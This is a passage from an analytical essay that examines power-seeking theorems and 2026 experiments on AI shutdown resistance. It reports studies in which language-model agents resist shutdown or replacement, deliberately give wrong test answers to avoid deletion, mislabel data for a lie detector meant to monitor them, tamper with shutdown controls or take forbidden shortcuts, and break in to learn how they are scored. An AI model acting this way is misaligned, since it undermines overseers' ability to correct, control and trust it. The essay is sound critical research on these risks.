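where z is the level of the trait, w is the number of copies, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive if carriers of the trait tend to leave more copies. Suppose half of an agent's attempts at a task earn a reward, and training gives those attempts twice as much weight as the rest. If the agent makes a backup of its work in 60 per cent of the rewarded attempts and 20 per cent of the others, the average is 40 per cent to begin with. The covariance is 0.1 and the average weight is 1.5, so the share rises by 0.1/1.5, to about 47 per cent. Backups spread even if nobody rewarded them directly.

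*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first tests the equation on a simple policy that keeps a separate entry for each action. Rewards depended on a hidden quality of the actions, and the experimenters varied its correlation with another trait. They trained the policy with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group. Traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. The reward function was the same in every run, so the reward alone did not determine which traits spread.

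In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If developers spread 1,000 rounds of training evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets at most ten chances to earn reinforcement, while a strategy that works on all of them gets a thousand. Similarly, in a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very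 rare.

The growth of reward-seeking in o3 fits this prediction, but reinforcement learning does not always produce it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such growth in the same kind of test on Olmo 3, an openly documented language model.

 The two models differ in many ways, so the failure doesn't reveal whether the variety of the training made the difference.

Power-seeking could spread in the same way if it correlated with reward during training, much as Turner later suggested. This argument doesn't assume that agents are optimal or that goals are evenly distributed. It also doesn't establish whether agents would tend to avoid or accept shutdown, because that depends on what the training rewards.

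### What the models have in common

| Model | Where the goal comes from | What the agent does | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbits (2021) | Every reshuffling counts equally | Follows an optimal policy | The side that contains a copy of the other's options wins or draws in every orbit, if the theorems' other conditions hold |
| Regions and resources | Any goal with little at stake in a region | Follows an optimal plan | It takes useful resources that pay for themselves |
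| Random desires | An independent draw for each possible world | Maximizes expected utility | It favours certainty, later choices and, in many cases, keeping its desires, but not resources or survival in general |
| Decision trees | Any draw that treats outcomes alike | Maximizes expected utility | It tends to choose more power where the options can be ranked, and often they can't |
| Training-compatible goals | An even draw from the goals that fit the training | Acts optimally for the goal it learned | It avoids shutdown in a new situation for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals |
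| Small changes | A known reward function, or none | Acts near-optimally, or follows a fixed policy | If it shuts down now, it still will after a small enough change, unless something closely imitates shutdown |
| Trait selection | The model doesn't need one | Does what training has reinforced | Traits that go along with reward become more common |

One conclusion holds in all the models that treat the goal as unknown and either count possible goals or draw one at random. Suppose one of two choices lets the agent bring about everything the other does, just as reliably, once the outcomes are relabelled. If the agent cares only about outcomes, and every way of reshuffling its goal's values among them is equally likely, then it is at least as likely to favour that choice as the other. This is true whether the agent collects rewards along the way or cares only about where it ends up. Broader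 claims are less robust. The general tendency to gather resources disappears when gathering them has drawbacks, the general tendency to survive disappears in the roulette game, and not all of an agent's options can be ranked by power.

Most of these models handle goals in the same way, which makes their agreement less impressive. Tarsney's random draws give all the members of an orbit the same probability, so anything that wins or ties in every orbit is at least as likely as the alternative under every such draw. Gallow's draws are a special case of this when all the numbers come from the same distribution. Krakovna and Kramar apply the 2022 theorem directly to a smaller set of goals. The models are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on using an MDP, but they provide no evidence that real goals are spread evenly. If training strongly favours some goals over their reshufflings, all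 of the models' forecasts can be wrong.

Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 model and that the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares is an exception. Their theorem provides a separate argument because it doesn't count goals. But like the 2021 model, it assumes a perfect optimizer, and it reaches a different conclusion, about resources the agent can acquire without a net loss. Agreement between the two supports the general idea that unused opportunities attract optimizers, but is little evidence of how strong the attraction is.

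The trait models would be the most independent check, because they don't assume that agents are optimal or that goals are evenly spread. They don't yet predict that agents will avoid shutdown, because that depends on what developers reward. Habits that prevent interruption should spread if developers interrupt some training episodes and give no reward for them, but habits of stopping should spread if developers give full reward for stopping when asked. The number of options on each side would matter only indirectly. For example, an agent exploring at random might find ways of staying on more often than ways of stopping, so training would have more of them to reinforce.

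## What does the behaviour of trained systems show about the theorems?

Counts of wasps supported Fisher's reasoning because the share of sons changed with the number of mothers. To support the power-seeking theorems in the same way, researchers would have to vary the number of outcomes a choice makes available and find that trained agents chose differently. Most experiments so far have only measured how often agents avoid shutdown. Some writers still explain the results by instrumental convergence. For example, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) does so for tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research.

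At least four things could make a language model resist shutdown:

- It may read its instructions as an order to finish the task first.
- It may imitate human writing, in which people and fictional robots try to stay alive.
- It may carry on out of habit, because training rewarded finished work.
- It may reason that it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

Even a model that reasons about its goal may not be responding to the factor the theorems isolate, which is how many outcomes an action leaves open. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, has a reason to stay on regardless of how many outcomes that leaves open.

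### Agents that read nothing

Instructions and human writing can't influence an agent that never reads text. Researchers often train such agents in gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, writes that researchers have already measured power-seeking at gridworld scale, and cites a software tool called POWERplay. As Clark describes it, the tool measures incentives rather than the behaviour of trained agents.

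In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues trained two well-known algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, in a gridworld designed to test how agents respond to interruption. Rainbow allowed shutdown and A2C learned to resist it, according to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024). Rainbow estimates how much reward each action will bring, whereas A2C adjusts its policy directly. Earlier theoretical work had predicted that Rainbow would accept interruption. Both algorithms faced the same board with the same places to go, so the number of outcomes can't explain why they behaved differently, and a forecast based only on the environment would have been wrong about one of them.

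Thornley and colleagues changed the reward instead. In one of their nine gridworlds, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. In a short run the best it can do is collect a coin worth 2, and in a long run it can reach a coin worth 3. With ordinary rewards and little discounting, it does best by pressing the button. The experimenters wanted an agent that didn't care how long it ran, so they let it play many runs in a row and set the reward for a coin of value c in run i at

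λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of the bigger coin. The power of λ gives a higher reward for lengths the agent has chosen less often. For example, if λ is 0.9 and the first run was long, a perfect second run earns about 0.95 if it is long and 1.05 if short. The agent can't tell one run from another, so its best policy is to press the button half the time.

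The agents learned to collect coins effectively while choosing between the lengths largely at random, on boards where an ordinary reward can make delaying shutdown the better choice. What agents do about shutdown therefore depends heavily on how people reward them. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern most reward functions, not all of them. The theorems also don't cover the new reward, because it depends on earlier runs as well as on the current state. The result shows that designers can avoid the incentive to delay shutdown without removing any of the agent's options.

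### The maths problems

The best-known tests on language models come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next use of the command would start a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

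The models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were still ambiguous, since a model could not tell which of two orders took priority or how it was supposed to shut down. They told three models to give shutdown priority by continuing to run the command. Thorstad reports that resistance then fell to zero. It stayed there when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them after their deletion, a condition in which a strong wish to survive should have been most visible.

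Palisade based its reply on its own tests with clearer wording. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the model was told to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can be hard to remove from some models. The title of their journal paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, nevertheless attributes the behaviour to unfinished work rather than a wish to survive.

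The DeepMind result is good evidence that those three models had no desire for survival strong enough to override a clear order. It is weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning, because a model may recognise that staying on would help with the maths and still give more weight to the order. The order then works like the penalty c in the earlier version of Russell's coffee example. Ambiguous instructions and instrumental reasoning can also operate together, because a model that thinks the maths comes first has an instrumental reason to stay on.

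Thorstad further objects to treating the tests as evidence of catastrophic risk because they involved a single task and no serious harm, and because resistance under the clearer orders came mostly from one of the thirteen models. The tests have a more basic limitation as evidence about the theorems, which is that they never varied the number of outcomes. Each model had some problems left to solve if it stayed on and none if it didn't.

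### What the tests of 2026 changed

A model may also ignore a shutdown request because it can't tell whether the request is genuine. Attackers sometimes hide commands in the files a model reads, so ignoring an unexpected order to stop can be sensible. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted one of six stop requests at ten different points in recorded programming sessions, and let seven models verify the sender's digital signature before responding. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of tasks, 1.4 per cent on another and 3.6 per cent on a third.

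The rates were usually much higher without the signature check. On the third set, which consists of command-line tasks, the rate rose from zero to 23 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. Those two models were also the least likely to obey fake stop requests that Biyani and colleagues hid in data files. Fable 5 obeyed one of 32 and Qwen none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. Some apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be caution about requests from unverified sources.

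But caution doesn't explain everything. In the recorded conversations with developers, about three fifths of the refusals and delays came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly done. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its computing budget as a deadline: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the bug-fixing tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a session to 1.2 per cent near the end. This looks more like a habit of finishing tasks than resistance that depends on how much the model could still do, since one might expect such resistance to fall as the work ran out. On the command-line tasks, however, the rate peaked in the middle and then fell.

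Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closer to testing instrumental reasoning by varying how useful a shortcut was. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking computing credits from another team or tampering with a shutdown control. Each task had eight versions, and each model tried each version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those 86 runs.

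| Version of the task | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden but useful, official route blocked | 37 of 210 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 of 210 |

The last two rows have the same permission and differ only in whether the shortcut helps, so the models were not just taking whatever route was available. This is fairly good evidence that usefulness affects what the models do, whether they reason about it each time or have learned a habit of taking useful shortcuts. Describing the task as critical made no difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that usefulness for one task doesn't establish convergence across final goals. The theorems are about that convergence, but these tests gave every model the same goal in each task.

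A model that resists may be protecting itself or its work. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person left the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand over to a replacement. In 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse a change to itself. The study also included pairs of scenarios with the same decision, where the agent stood to lose in one and someone or something else did in the other.

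| Behaviour | When the agent itself bears the cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels data used to train a lie detector | 21% (it will monitor the agent) | 7% (it will monitor another AI agent or a person) |
| Gives wrong answers in a test on purpose | 24% (a high score means deletion) | 5% (the score has no such consequence) |
| Resists deleting itself and its memory | 10% | 54% (the memory also holds a clinic's only notes) |
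| Resists a cost cut | 51% (it removes the agent) | 64% (it removes an ordinary tool) |

The first two rows suggest that agents sometimes act to protect themselves. In the other two, protecting someone's work or an ordinary tool mattered at least as much. The agents' stated reasons show a similar division. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's settings and data, the share of episodes in which the agent resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while the share in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12 per cent.

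The restricted mode is the change closest to the one the theorems call for, since a restricted agent can do more than a deleted one. But deletion is also more like death, and a model that imitates human writing would resist it more for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues caution that the models' stated reasons may not be their real ones.

Imitation is hard to rule out in other designs too. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini and colleagues (2026) give a model the same performance figures in two roles. The model might recommend keeping the current system when it plays that system, and replacing it when it plays the replacement. Such a reversal reveals bias, but a model imitating an ambitious job applicant would reverse its advice in the same way. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that all seven models they tested disobeyed instructions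 in order to keep another model from being shut down (Fortune, 2026). Saving another model keeps a model's own options open only if the other model is useful to it, so the theorems give no direct reason to expect this behaviour.

Training can also give many agents the same aim. The independent evaluator METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents in August 2026 and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored. This fits the growing attention to graders that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. Gaining access to learn about scoring is instrumental behaviour, but it serves a single aim the agents shared, whereas the theorems describe what many different aims have in common.

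| Experiment | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two algorithms in one gridworld | Instructions and imitation | Rewarded habits and, in principle, planning |
| Maths problems with clearer orders | In models that then complied, a wish to survive that outweighs clear orders | All four explanations of the original behaviour |
| Stop requests with a signature | Doubt about the sender, once the model has checked | Misreading the request, imitation, habits, instrumental reasoning |
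| Useful and useless shortcuts | A difference in permission, or a habit of taking every shortcut | A habit of taking useful shortcuts, instrumental reasoning |
| Same decision, different cost | Carelessness that affects all such decisions equally | Imitation, habits, instrumental reasoning |

### Changing only the number of outcomes

Turner and colleagues proved that optimal agents tend to head for larger sets of final states. A test of whether trained agents do the same could place a delivery robot between a red door and a blue one. Behind each door are one or more parcels, all equally far away, and the robot can deliver only one parcel. It shuts down if it delivers a parcel from behind the red door, and stays on with nothing more to gain if it delivers one from behind the blue door. Each parcel has a different value, and the values are the robot's goal.

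The experimenters would create several hundred goals by reshuffling the values among the parcels, and train a new robot for each goal. They would use the same algorithm and amount of training for every robot, and change only how many parcels are behind each door. If there are *a* parcels behind the red door and *b* behind the blue, the best parcel is behind the blue door for *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the reshuffled goals.

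| Parcels behind red (shuts down) | Parcels behind blue (stays on) | Share choosing blue if only the best parcel matters | Share choosing blue if robots always avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Nearly every explanation of shutdown resistance predicts that robots will choose the blue door when there is more behind it. Only the explanation based on the theorems' factor predicts that most robots will choose to shut down when there is more behind the red door. With 200 goals in each row, chance would rarely move a share by more than about 7 percentage points, so the rows would be easy to tell apart.

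A robot that explores at random may find more of the parcels behind the door that has more of them, and then prefer that door because it never learned about the alternatives. To prevent this, the experimenters need to start equal numbers of training runs next to each parcel and check that the robot can deliver any parcel when only that parcel earns a reward. They should also run a version in which all the parcels behind one door have the same value. Adding more of them then gives the robot nothing better to choose, so the share of robots choosing the blue door should stay at 50 per cent if the two doors' values are swapped in half of the runs. If that share still rises with the number of parcels, the robots are responding to the number of parcels rather than their value.

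For a language model, the experimenters could put the list of values in the prompt, but that would mostly test whether the model can find the largest number. They would learn more by training copies of one model on different values, without stating those values, and then testing the copies in an unfamiliar building. This would also provide evidence about Krakovna and Kramar's prediction about new situations. To check for imitation, the experimenters could describe the red door's ending as "shutdown" in half of the tests and as "the end of the shift" in the rest.

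If the robots could deliver every parcel but the share choosing blue stayed the same in every row, the number of outcomes would have no detectable effect on these trained agents, which would count directly against the factor. If robots chose blue in nearly every run, including those with nine parcels behind the red door, they would be avoiding shutdown for some reason other than the number of outcomes. If the share moved in the predicted direction but by less than predicted, say from 45 to 60 per cent, that would indicate a real but weak influence.

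To find out how much the factor matters for real systems, the experimenters would have to repeat the test with goals that developers train for, without reshuffling them.

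## When does citing the theorems claim more than they show?

Writers on AI risk cite the theorems for at least four purposes: to rebut the charge that fear of power-seeking AI is just anthropomorphism, to show that a pressure towards power exists, to set a default expectation about systems nobody has examined, and to forecast what trained systems will do. A citation can be accurate for one of these purposes but claim too much for another.

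### What the 2021 paper claimed

All four uses already appear in the 2021 paper.

| Use | Wording in the 2021 paper | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | Power-seeking tendencies arise "not from anthropomorphism" | An agent without human instincts could seek power |
| Pressure | "Many real-world environments have symmetries which produce power-seeking incentives" | Real systems face such choices and respond to them |
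| Default | "an arbitrary reward function incentivizes power-seeking behavior" | We know nothing that favours some reward functions over others |
| Forecast | Agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible" | Real agents optimize, and their goals are spread roughly as the count assumes |

The last quotation is about a hypothetical agent that already optimizes average reward, so it is a forecast only for such agents. Even for them, it goes slightly beyond the mathematics, because the corollary about shutdown requires that the agent can reach some other lasting state with certainty. A robot that fights its operators might lose and be dismantled instead of switched off, so the corollary doesn't cover that case.

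Turner and colleagues extrapolated further when they conjectured that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". None of their theorems involves resources or a second agent that could lose them. The conjecture is natural because resources usually give an agent more options, but more options for one agent don't always mean fewer for others. In one of their own examples, keeping options open makes a robot more careful with other people's property. The robot moves through a room that contains a vase, and because breaking the vase is irreversible, their results suggest that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away.

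Turner and colleagues also made "no claims about when" large-scale power-seeking could become plausible, and said they had not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Nor did they yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. This last disclaimer matters most for arguments about risk, because it leaves open the whole step from the theorems to harm. Quoting the sentence about deactivation without it makes the paper's claims look stronger than they are.

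### Anthropomorphism and incentives

The theorems are most useful for rebutting the claim that an agent needs a survival instinct to resist shutdown. Russell's coffee robot was already a counterexample, and the theorems show that the result doesn't depend on the goal of fetching coffee. In suitable environments, if you reassign a goal's rewards among the possible outcomes in every way, the resulting goals that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour avoiding it.

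Clark uses the theorems in this way, arguing that an agent "does not need to want power" and needs only a goal it has not yet achieved. This claim is slightly too broad, because the agent's goal could be to be switched off, but it answers the objection that only a machine with human urges would resist being switched off.

Picturing an AI system as a tireless planner with one fixed goal may still be a projection, in this case of the ideal rational agent from economics. The theorems assume such an agent, so they can't be evidence that AI systems will resemble one.

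Showing that a pressure exists also requires showing that it acts on the systems in question. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites the theorems in a section called "Many Goals Incentivize Power-Seeking". It reports that optimal policies for a randomly drawn reward function "statistically tend to move to high-power states" in many kinds of environment. This summary is fair, and the heading claims only an incentive. Richard Ngo had doubts about the theory and had compared optimal policies to cheat sheets, but the citation is careful.

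Their next sentence needs more qualification. They write that the results "extend to" a class of suboptimal policies and to agents that learn goals of their own. The first extension still assumes that the agent can bring about whatever it picks, and the second assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. A reader who isn't told about these conditions could think the results now cover ordinary trained systems.

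However, the argument Ngo and colleagues make depends little on the theorems. They argue separately that training tends to produce goals that consistently correlate with reward, some of which nobody intended. For example, if human supervisors sometimes reward answers because of their own false beliefs, a system may learn to be convincing instead of truthful. If many tasks require resources, it may learn the goal of acquiring resources. These are claims about training, and evidence for a pressure on trained systems has to come from training.

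### A default expectation

A default expectation is a belief to hold until something more specific is known. A well-known example appears in Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which considers systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect the world. If such a system sometimes plans in pursuit of goals its designers did not intend, then "in general and by default, we should expect" it to seek power in unintended ways too. Carlsmith's main reason is that power is useful for almost any objective, and in a footnote he describes the work by Turner's group as "a formal version of a similar argument".

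The footnote is accurate. Carlsmith reasons that an agent with more options is more likely to find an outcome it prefers among them, which is also the idea behind the count of reshuffled goals. But he assumes from the start that the system plans and that some of its goals are bad, and the theorems don't make either assumption more likely.

Carlsmith's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. He calls a system "fully PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking, only if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways, so one bad response to one bizarre input would disqualify it. He calls a system "practically PS-aligned" if it behaves well on the inputs it actually receives, and he says that this is what ultimately matters. If we expect a system not to be fully PS-aligned, we can still infer little about how often it would seek power in use.

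He also calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, "not a conceptual claim", and describes how it could be false. An AI system that runs an electrical grid might wrongly send all the power to one town, and plan cleverly to do so, without ever considering plans to gain control over people. Training might teach the system not to consider such plans, because developers penalize the power-seeking they can see.

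But Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to move blocks and ramps and lock them in place so that the seekers couldn't use them. This is better evidence about trained systems than a theorem about optimal policies, although Carlsmith notes that it isn't clear how much these agents planned. The evidence also comes from a single game, in which controlling the blocks helped the hiders directly.

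Used as a default, the theorems are a reason to ask whether a particular system would seek power. They don't give a prior probability that it would, because even someone who knows nothing else about the system knows that somebody designed it for a purpose. Once developers have chosen its rewards and tested it, what they know about it should replace the default.

### Where citations become forecasts

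The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) shows how to discuss mathematical findings like these without turning them into a forecast. It says that many idealized goal-directed agents "could have a tendency to 'seek power'" by accumulating resources and avoiding deactivation, but that it is "unclear how well these findings will apply" to real general-purpose systems.

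Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, are less careful. They propose to govern groups of AI agents through monitoring, rules and sanctions, because they doubt that training alone can control such agents. They write that certain "environmental symmetries are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power". This is correct, and almost word for word from the abstract of the 2021 paper, but it appears under the heading "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals". The theorems take an agent's goal as given, so they can't explain how a system develops one.

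Pierucci and colleagues also cite a review that found no clear cases of today's AI deliberately seeking power in the full sense, "likely because they are not yet sophisticated enough". The agent that never got out of the first room in Montezuma's Revenge showed that ability does matter. But training that gives systems other goals could equally explain the lack of clear cases, and the theorems give no reason to prefer the first explanation. If we always explain a failure to find power-seeking by saying that the systems are too simple, no observation of existing systems could count against the prediction.

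Clark's paper, also from 2026, contains both careful and careless statements. Clark tells readers to "note the quantifier", because the theorem is about most reward functions and "not literally all", mentions Turner's warning about reward, and concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". But the paper also says that capable agents converge on common subgoals "whatever their terminal goal", and that power-seeking "is not a hypothesis about future superintelligences" because researchers have proved or measured it. The proofs are about optimal policies and other idealized agents, and whether a superintelligence would behave like one of them is still a hypothesis. Clark adds "We claim no more than that" after listing the settings in which the proofs and measurements hold, but people are likely to quote the opening words instead.

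Clark's main argument doesn't need the theorems. It starts from a single agent that expects to achieve X* if nobody interferes. If people intervene with probability v and each intervention costs the agent L on average, it can expect to achieve

X* − vL

If X* is 100, the loss L from intervention is 80 and the chance of intervention is 10 per cent, the agent's expected value is 92. The agent could gain up to 8 by making intervention less likely, as long as it sees no benefit in being corrected. Russell's coffee example relies on the same reasoning, which applies to one goal at a time and so doesn't involve a claim about most goals.

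Some overstatements don't cite the theorems at all. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, citing Bostrom and Omohundro, write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that several arguments and case studies strongly suggest that self-preservation and power-seeking are "likely to emerge, no matter the initial goal". The theorems would support only a more modest claim, because they allow for goals that favour shutdown.

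### Premise shifting

Suppose that the theorems did apply to trained systems. Thorstad argues that they would still support the wrong premise. He takes his account of the risk argument from Carlsmith, who reasons as follows:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the intended goals will be much harder to build than agents with unintended goals that still look attractive to use.
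4. Some of these misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad thinks that this argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems offer something closer to a claim he calls Shutdown Avoidance, that an agent whose goals would already lead to that result will probably resist being switched off. This answers the objection that we could always pull the plug, but it doesn't show that agents will have such goals in the first place. Thorstad calls the move from one claim to the other "premise shifting".

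Thorstad considers two ways to connect them. The first is that an agent that wants to preserve its options would take as many resources as possible and stop people from closing any options off. He answers, following Gallow, that disempowering humanity might itself close options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also value its options without valuing them above everything else. The second way is that the theorems are explicitly about seeking power. But POWER is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea has reason to seek it too.

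Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish how much power an agent would seek. They don't distinguish between a robot that avoids shutdown by locking the door until it has delivered the coffee and one that avoids shutdown by taking over the world. But his objection is less complete in two other respects.

The theorems count harmless goals as well as catastrophic ones. If an agent with a harmless goal resists shutdown, people have lost some control over it, and they may be unable to correct it if the goal turns out to be more harmful than they thought. Avoiding shutdown can therefore be a small case of seeking power over people, as well as something a dangerous agent does afterwards.

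Second, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth step needs only some. Imagine 1,000 AI systems that each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of seeking catastrophic power. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 per cent, even though nearly all are harmless. (Systems that share their training would not be independent, so the real figure could be much lower or, if the shared training is bad, many could fail together.)

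This second point defends the risk argument against part of Thorstad's criticism, but it also makes the theorems less relevant to that argument. If a few dangerous systems are enough to create the risk, it doesn't matter much what most reward functions favour. The argument could succeed even if most of them favoured shutdown. Developers might also reliably avoid the ones that favour staying on, so the argument could fail even if those were the majority.

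### Does a risk argument need a forecast?

The best defence of citing the theorems is that people can have reason to take precautions without predicting that an agent will seek power. Tarsney gives a version of this argument. Suppose most possible goals would lead a rational agent to seek power. Intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, so a very capable agent could still have one of these. If it is also hard to be sure, before releasing an agent, that training has given it the intended goals, then we shouldn't be "*extremely* confident" that it won't seek power, and we may need that much confidence when the possible harm is catastrophic.

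This argument requires much less of the theorems than a forecast does. They only have to make power-seeking a possibility that developers need to rule out, and the argument then depends mostly on the claim that ruling it out is hard. One reason to believe that claim, given by Ngo and colleagues, is that a system able to tell testing from real use might behave well only during tests. Tarsney himself is unsure how much weight to give the argument, because he thinks it unclear whether reliably removing unwanted tendencies will be difficult. He also thinks that earlier power-seeking theorems give limited support even to the argument's starting point, since they rely on substantial assumptions about agents' goals and the decisions they face.

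Other writers state the defence more briefly. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues present the premises about power-seeking in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) as "plausible but not certain" reasons for paying attention. Ngo and colleagues argue that targeted research is needed if the risks "will plausibly emerge" from current methods. Bengio and colleagues go further, writing that researchers have described ways of losing control "without arguments proving their impossibility".

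The last version sets too low a standard, because a possibility needs some positive support before it deserves attention. For example, nobody has proved that advanced agents can't retire to Thorstad's Dreamland and count sheep, but that is no reason to plan for it. The theorems provide a little support by showing that an incentive to avoid shutdown is not confined to a few odd goals, and the arguments about training provide more.

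The amount of support needed depends on what people want to do about the risk. If a safeguard costs $1 and would certainly prevent a loss of $1,000, it is worth having when the chance of that loss is above 0.1 per cent. If it costs $100, the chance has to be above 10 per cent. A plausible pressure towards seeking power can justify experiments, monitoring and a working off switch, which cost little compared with the possible harm. Thorstad argues similarly that an unprecedented level of international concern needs an equally strong argument. For expensive measures, somebody has to estimate the probability of harm, and the theorems give no way to determine whether it is nearer to 0.01 per cent or 10 per cent.

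### One citation rewritten

The passage from Pierucci and colleagues needs few corrections to its mathematics, but many to what a reader would take from it. An accurate version could read:

Turner and colleagues studied agents that always find the plan with the highest average reward, in environments with a finite number of states. If shutdown is permanent and the agent can be sure of reaching some other state where it can stay, then for any reward function, at least as many of its reshuffled versions favour ending up outside shutdown as favour ending up in it. This is a reason to test trained systems for resistance to shutdown, but it doesn't establish how likely they are to resist, because the theorems don't cover how training produces goals. A review found no clear examples of full intentional power-seeking in current systems, which may lack the ability or may have other goals.

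| Original | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals" | The heading is about what serves many goals | The theorems don't explain how systems develop goals |
| "Certain environmental symmetries" | The passage gives the conditions for the result about shutdown | Readers can check whether a real case meets them |
| "optimal policies" | The agents "always find the plan with the highest average reward" | "Optimal" is easy to read as "very capable" |
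| "tend to" | The passage compares numbers of reshuffled reward functions | "Tend to" sounds like a probability |
| "seek power over the environment" | The agents end up outside shutdown | "Power" suggests power over people, which the theorems don't cover |
| "likely because they are not yet sophisticated enough" | The passage gives two possible explanations | The theorems don't favour either one |

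A writer with room for only one sentence could instead write, "In some idealized environments, at least as many versions of any goal favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it, but this does not show how often trained systems will resist shutdown."
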